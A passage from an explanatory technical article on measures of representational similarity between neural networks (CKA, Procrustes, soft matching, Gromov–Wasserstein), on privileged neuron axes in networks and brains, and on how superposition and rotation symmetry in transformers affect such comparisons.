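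Matching each neuron independently to its best partner, as Li and colleagues did in one of their analyses, avoids this but favours wide layers. If Y contains every neuron of X along with many unrelated ones, X matches Y perfectly. Soft matching has the opposite problem because it must match every neuron, including those with no counterpart. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) addresses the case where only some neurons correspond.

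In the running example, soft matching reverses the verdict of the rotation-invariant measures.

| Score | X and rotated copy Y | X and distorted table Z |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 |
| Procrustes similarity | 1 | 0.80 |
| Soft matching correlation | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron in Z is a neuron in X multiplied by a positive number, so each correlation is 1. In Y, one neuron matches exactly and the other has its sign reversed, so the correlations are 1 and −1, which average to zero.

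### Rotating one network on purpose

Khosla and Williams used this sensitivity to test whether networks share axes. They computed the soft matching score for two trained networks, then rotated one network's activations in small steps towards a random orientation, recomputing the score at each step. If the original axes had been unrelated, the rotation should not have changed the score on average.

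The next table shows what happens when X is compared with copies of itself at increasing angles.

| Angle | Soft matching correlation | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With real networks, the soft matching score also fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in early and late layers of image classifiers trained from different seeds, and for pairs with different architectures or training datasets. The axes therefore agree more than they would by chance. But that is a modest standard, and the results of Li and colleagues show that many neurons can still lack a close partner.

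Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that axes are also consistent between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They call these axes *privileged*, and standard comparisons of models with brains can miss them. Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 pictures. Linear regression from each network to the scans ranked the networks and brain regions similarly, while soft matching favoured convolutional networks over transformers as models of the ventral stream, the pathway most associated with recognising objects. Khosla and Williams point out that this fits expectations, but that is weak evidence that a measure is right. A scan also averages over many neurons at each point, so its axes aren't those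 of single neurons.

Privileged axes may help a network perform its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers with an extra objective that either increased or decreased their alignment with a reference network's axes. The aligned networks were more accurate at every layer tested, especially the deeper ones. But alignment with a trained network may also transfer some of what that network learned, which would raise accuracy even if its axes had no special value.

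Yamins and Nayebi give a theoretical reason for neurons to match. They assume that an invertible affine map takes the inputs of a ReLU layer in one network to those of the corresponding layer in another, and that another such map does the same for the next layer.

1. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the next layer's input at the point where its own input crosses zero.
2. An invertible linear map can't create or remove a kink, so the kinks must occur in the same places in both networks.
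3. Neurons whose inputs cross zero in the same places must be rescaled copies of each other.

The argument covers only neurons that the network must use to solve the task. If there are at least m of these in a layer of width p, at least m/p of the layer's neurons must match. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little for hard tasks. But real networks match only approximately, and Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the constants in the approximate version of the theorem. They also cite experiments in which networks from different seeds matched well linearly before each nonlinearity but much less well after it, which would not happen if the networks' axes agreed closely.

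### The same readout from different neurons

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how neurons divide up a task while keeping the task fixed. They trained two groups of small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 seeds in each group. In one group, an extra loss term pulled together the responses of neurons that preferred the same digit, which produced clusters of neurons specialised for the same digit.

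They compared the neurons using the *encoding manifold*, a map that places neurons with similar responses near one another. They then computed the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*, which is based on the soft pairing of two sets of neurons that best preserves the distances within each set. The table shows how similar each group was to ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered neurons |
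|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The clustered networks also used more separate sets of neurons for different digits, although the extra loss encourages this. The evidence that behaviour changed is weaker. Accuracy on heavily blurred digits averaged 28.2 per cent for the clustered networks and 31.8 per cent for the ordinary ones, but the difference wasn't significant at any single level of blur.

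The experiment shows that CKA can be high even when the neurons are very different. CKA may still reflect such differences to some degree, since a loss term five times stronger lowered it to 0.936. The task may also make it unusually easy to change the neurons while keeping CKA high. Recognising ten digits probably requires few of the layer's 800 neurons, so Yamins and Nayebi's theorem guarantees little here. Those neurons also feed only the final linear layer, which could use a rotated version of their output equally well.

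Bertram and colleagues then analyzed recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. On the encoding manifold, retinal neurons form clusters that correspond to known cell types, while neurons in the primary visual cortex form a continuum. They took samples of about 100 neurons from each population, either spread across the manifold or concentrated in ten tight groups, and compared each sample with the full population. CKA was 0.97 for the spread-out sample and 0.98 for the concentrated one in the retina, and 0.92 and 0.93 in the primary visual cortex, but the Gromov–Wasserstein measure separated the two kinds of sample.

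These high CKA scores are less surprising given that the tables had only 48 rows, one for each combination of stimulus and direction, and uncorrected CKA is inflated when there are fewer inputs than neurons. The artificial networks gave less uniform results. In a model of the mouse visual system, CKA fell from 0.94 for the spread-out sample to 0.85 for the concentrated one, but in a vision transformer it rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

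The Gromov–Wasserstein distance uses only distances within each population, so it can pair neurons that respond to different inputs. In the running example, the two columns are √10 apart in both X and Z, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between X and Z would be zero if computed directly from the columns. It would still be zero if we shuffled the inputs in one of them. Soft matching compares responses to the same inputs, so it is better for finding out whether two networks contain the same detectors.

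### Features spread over several neurons

Interpretability researchers might find that one neuron in a network responds to curves, or that a direction in a layer's activations represents a particular concept. A high CKA between two models doesn't justify assuming that either kind of finding about one model also holds for the other.

If Y = XQ exactly, the activity of X along any direction v equals the activity of Y along Qᵀv, even when individual neurons don't match. When the match is only approximate, a feature in X may be missing from Y, because losing a feature that accounts for very little of the variance barely changes the similarity score. Suppose a feature has its own principal component with 0.1 per cent of the variance, in a layer with an effective dimension of 50. Deleting it leaves a CKA above 0.9999 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.9995.

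Comparing neurons can also miss features that two networks share. Networks can store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose two networks each store four features in two neurons, and only one feature is active at a time. In network A, features 1 and 2 push the first neuron in opposite directions, and features 3 and 4 do the same to the second. Network B instead pairs feature 1 with 3, and 2 with 4. Both networks store the same four features, but their soft matching correlation, CKA and Procrustes similarity are all only 0.5.

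A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any input, can separate such features. In the example, an autoencoder with four units could recover all four features from either network, and the units from one network would match those from the other perfectly. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that superposition lowers soft matching scores, and that separating the features first reveals similarity between models that comparing raw neurons misses.

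A mismatch between two models could, however, come from the autoencoders. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites research in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Training two autoencoders on the same model would show how much disagreement to expect when the network is identical.

Other researchers have looked for shared directions without requiring neurons to match. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found a common set. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human brain scans. Two networks could therefore resemble the brain equally well and still differ in most of their other features.

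### Layers with arbitrary axes

Sensitivity to axes is a drawback when the axes have no meaning. Between two runs of a word embedding, soft matching would detect a difference in orientation, even though it doesn't affect the cosines between words. The same applies to any layer whose output goes only to linear maps that can absorb the rotation.

Transformers contain both kinds of layer. The *residual stream*, the running total that each block reads and adds to, has the exact rotation symmetry that Ashkboos and colleagues used. But inside each block, the feed-forward part applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Yamins and Nayebi's theory therefore predicts privileged axes in the feed-forward neurons but not in the residual stream. They use this to explain why Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, did not find privileged axes in vision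 transformers. Testing the feed-forward neurons of the same models would check this explanation.

Two studies of vision transformers show the benefit of allowing rotations. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) found that adding a rotation to a neuron-matching method improved the alignment between models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligned the weights of separately trained models and measured the *loss barrier*, the rise in loss along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. With learned permutations alone, the barrier was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100. With a wider set of transformations that included rotations, it was 0.00 on both, so permutations alone had overstated the difference between the models.

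Even in the residual stream, the axes may not be completely arbitrary in practice, since massive activations appear in only a handful of columns. This asymmetry evidently arises during training, because the architecture treats every orientation alike.
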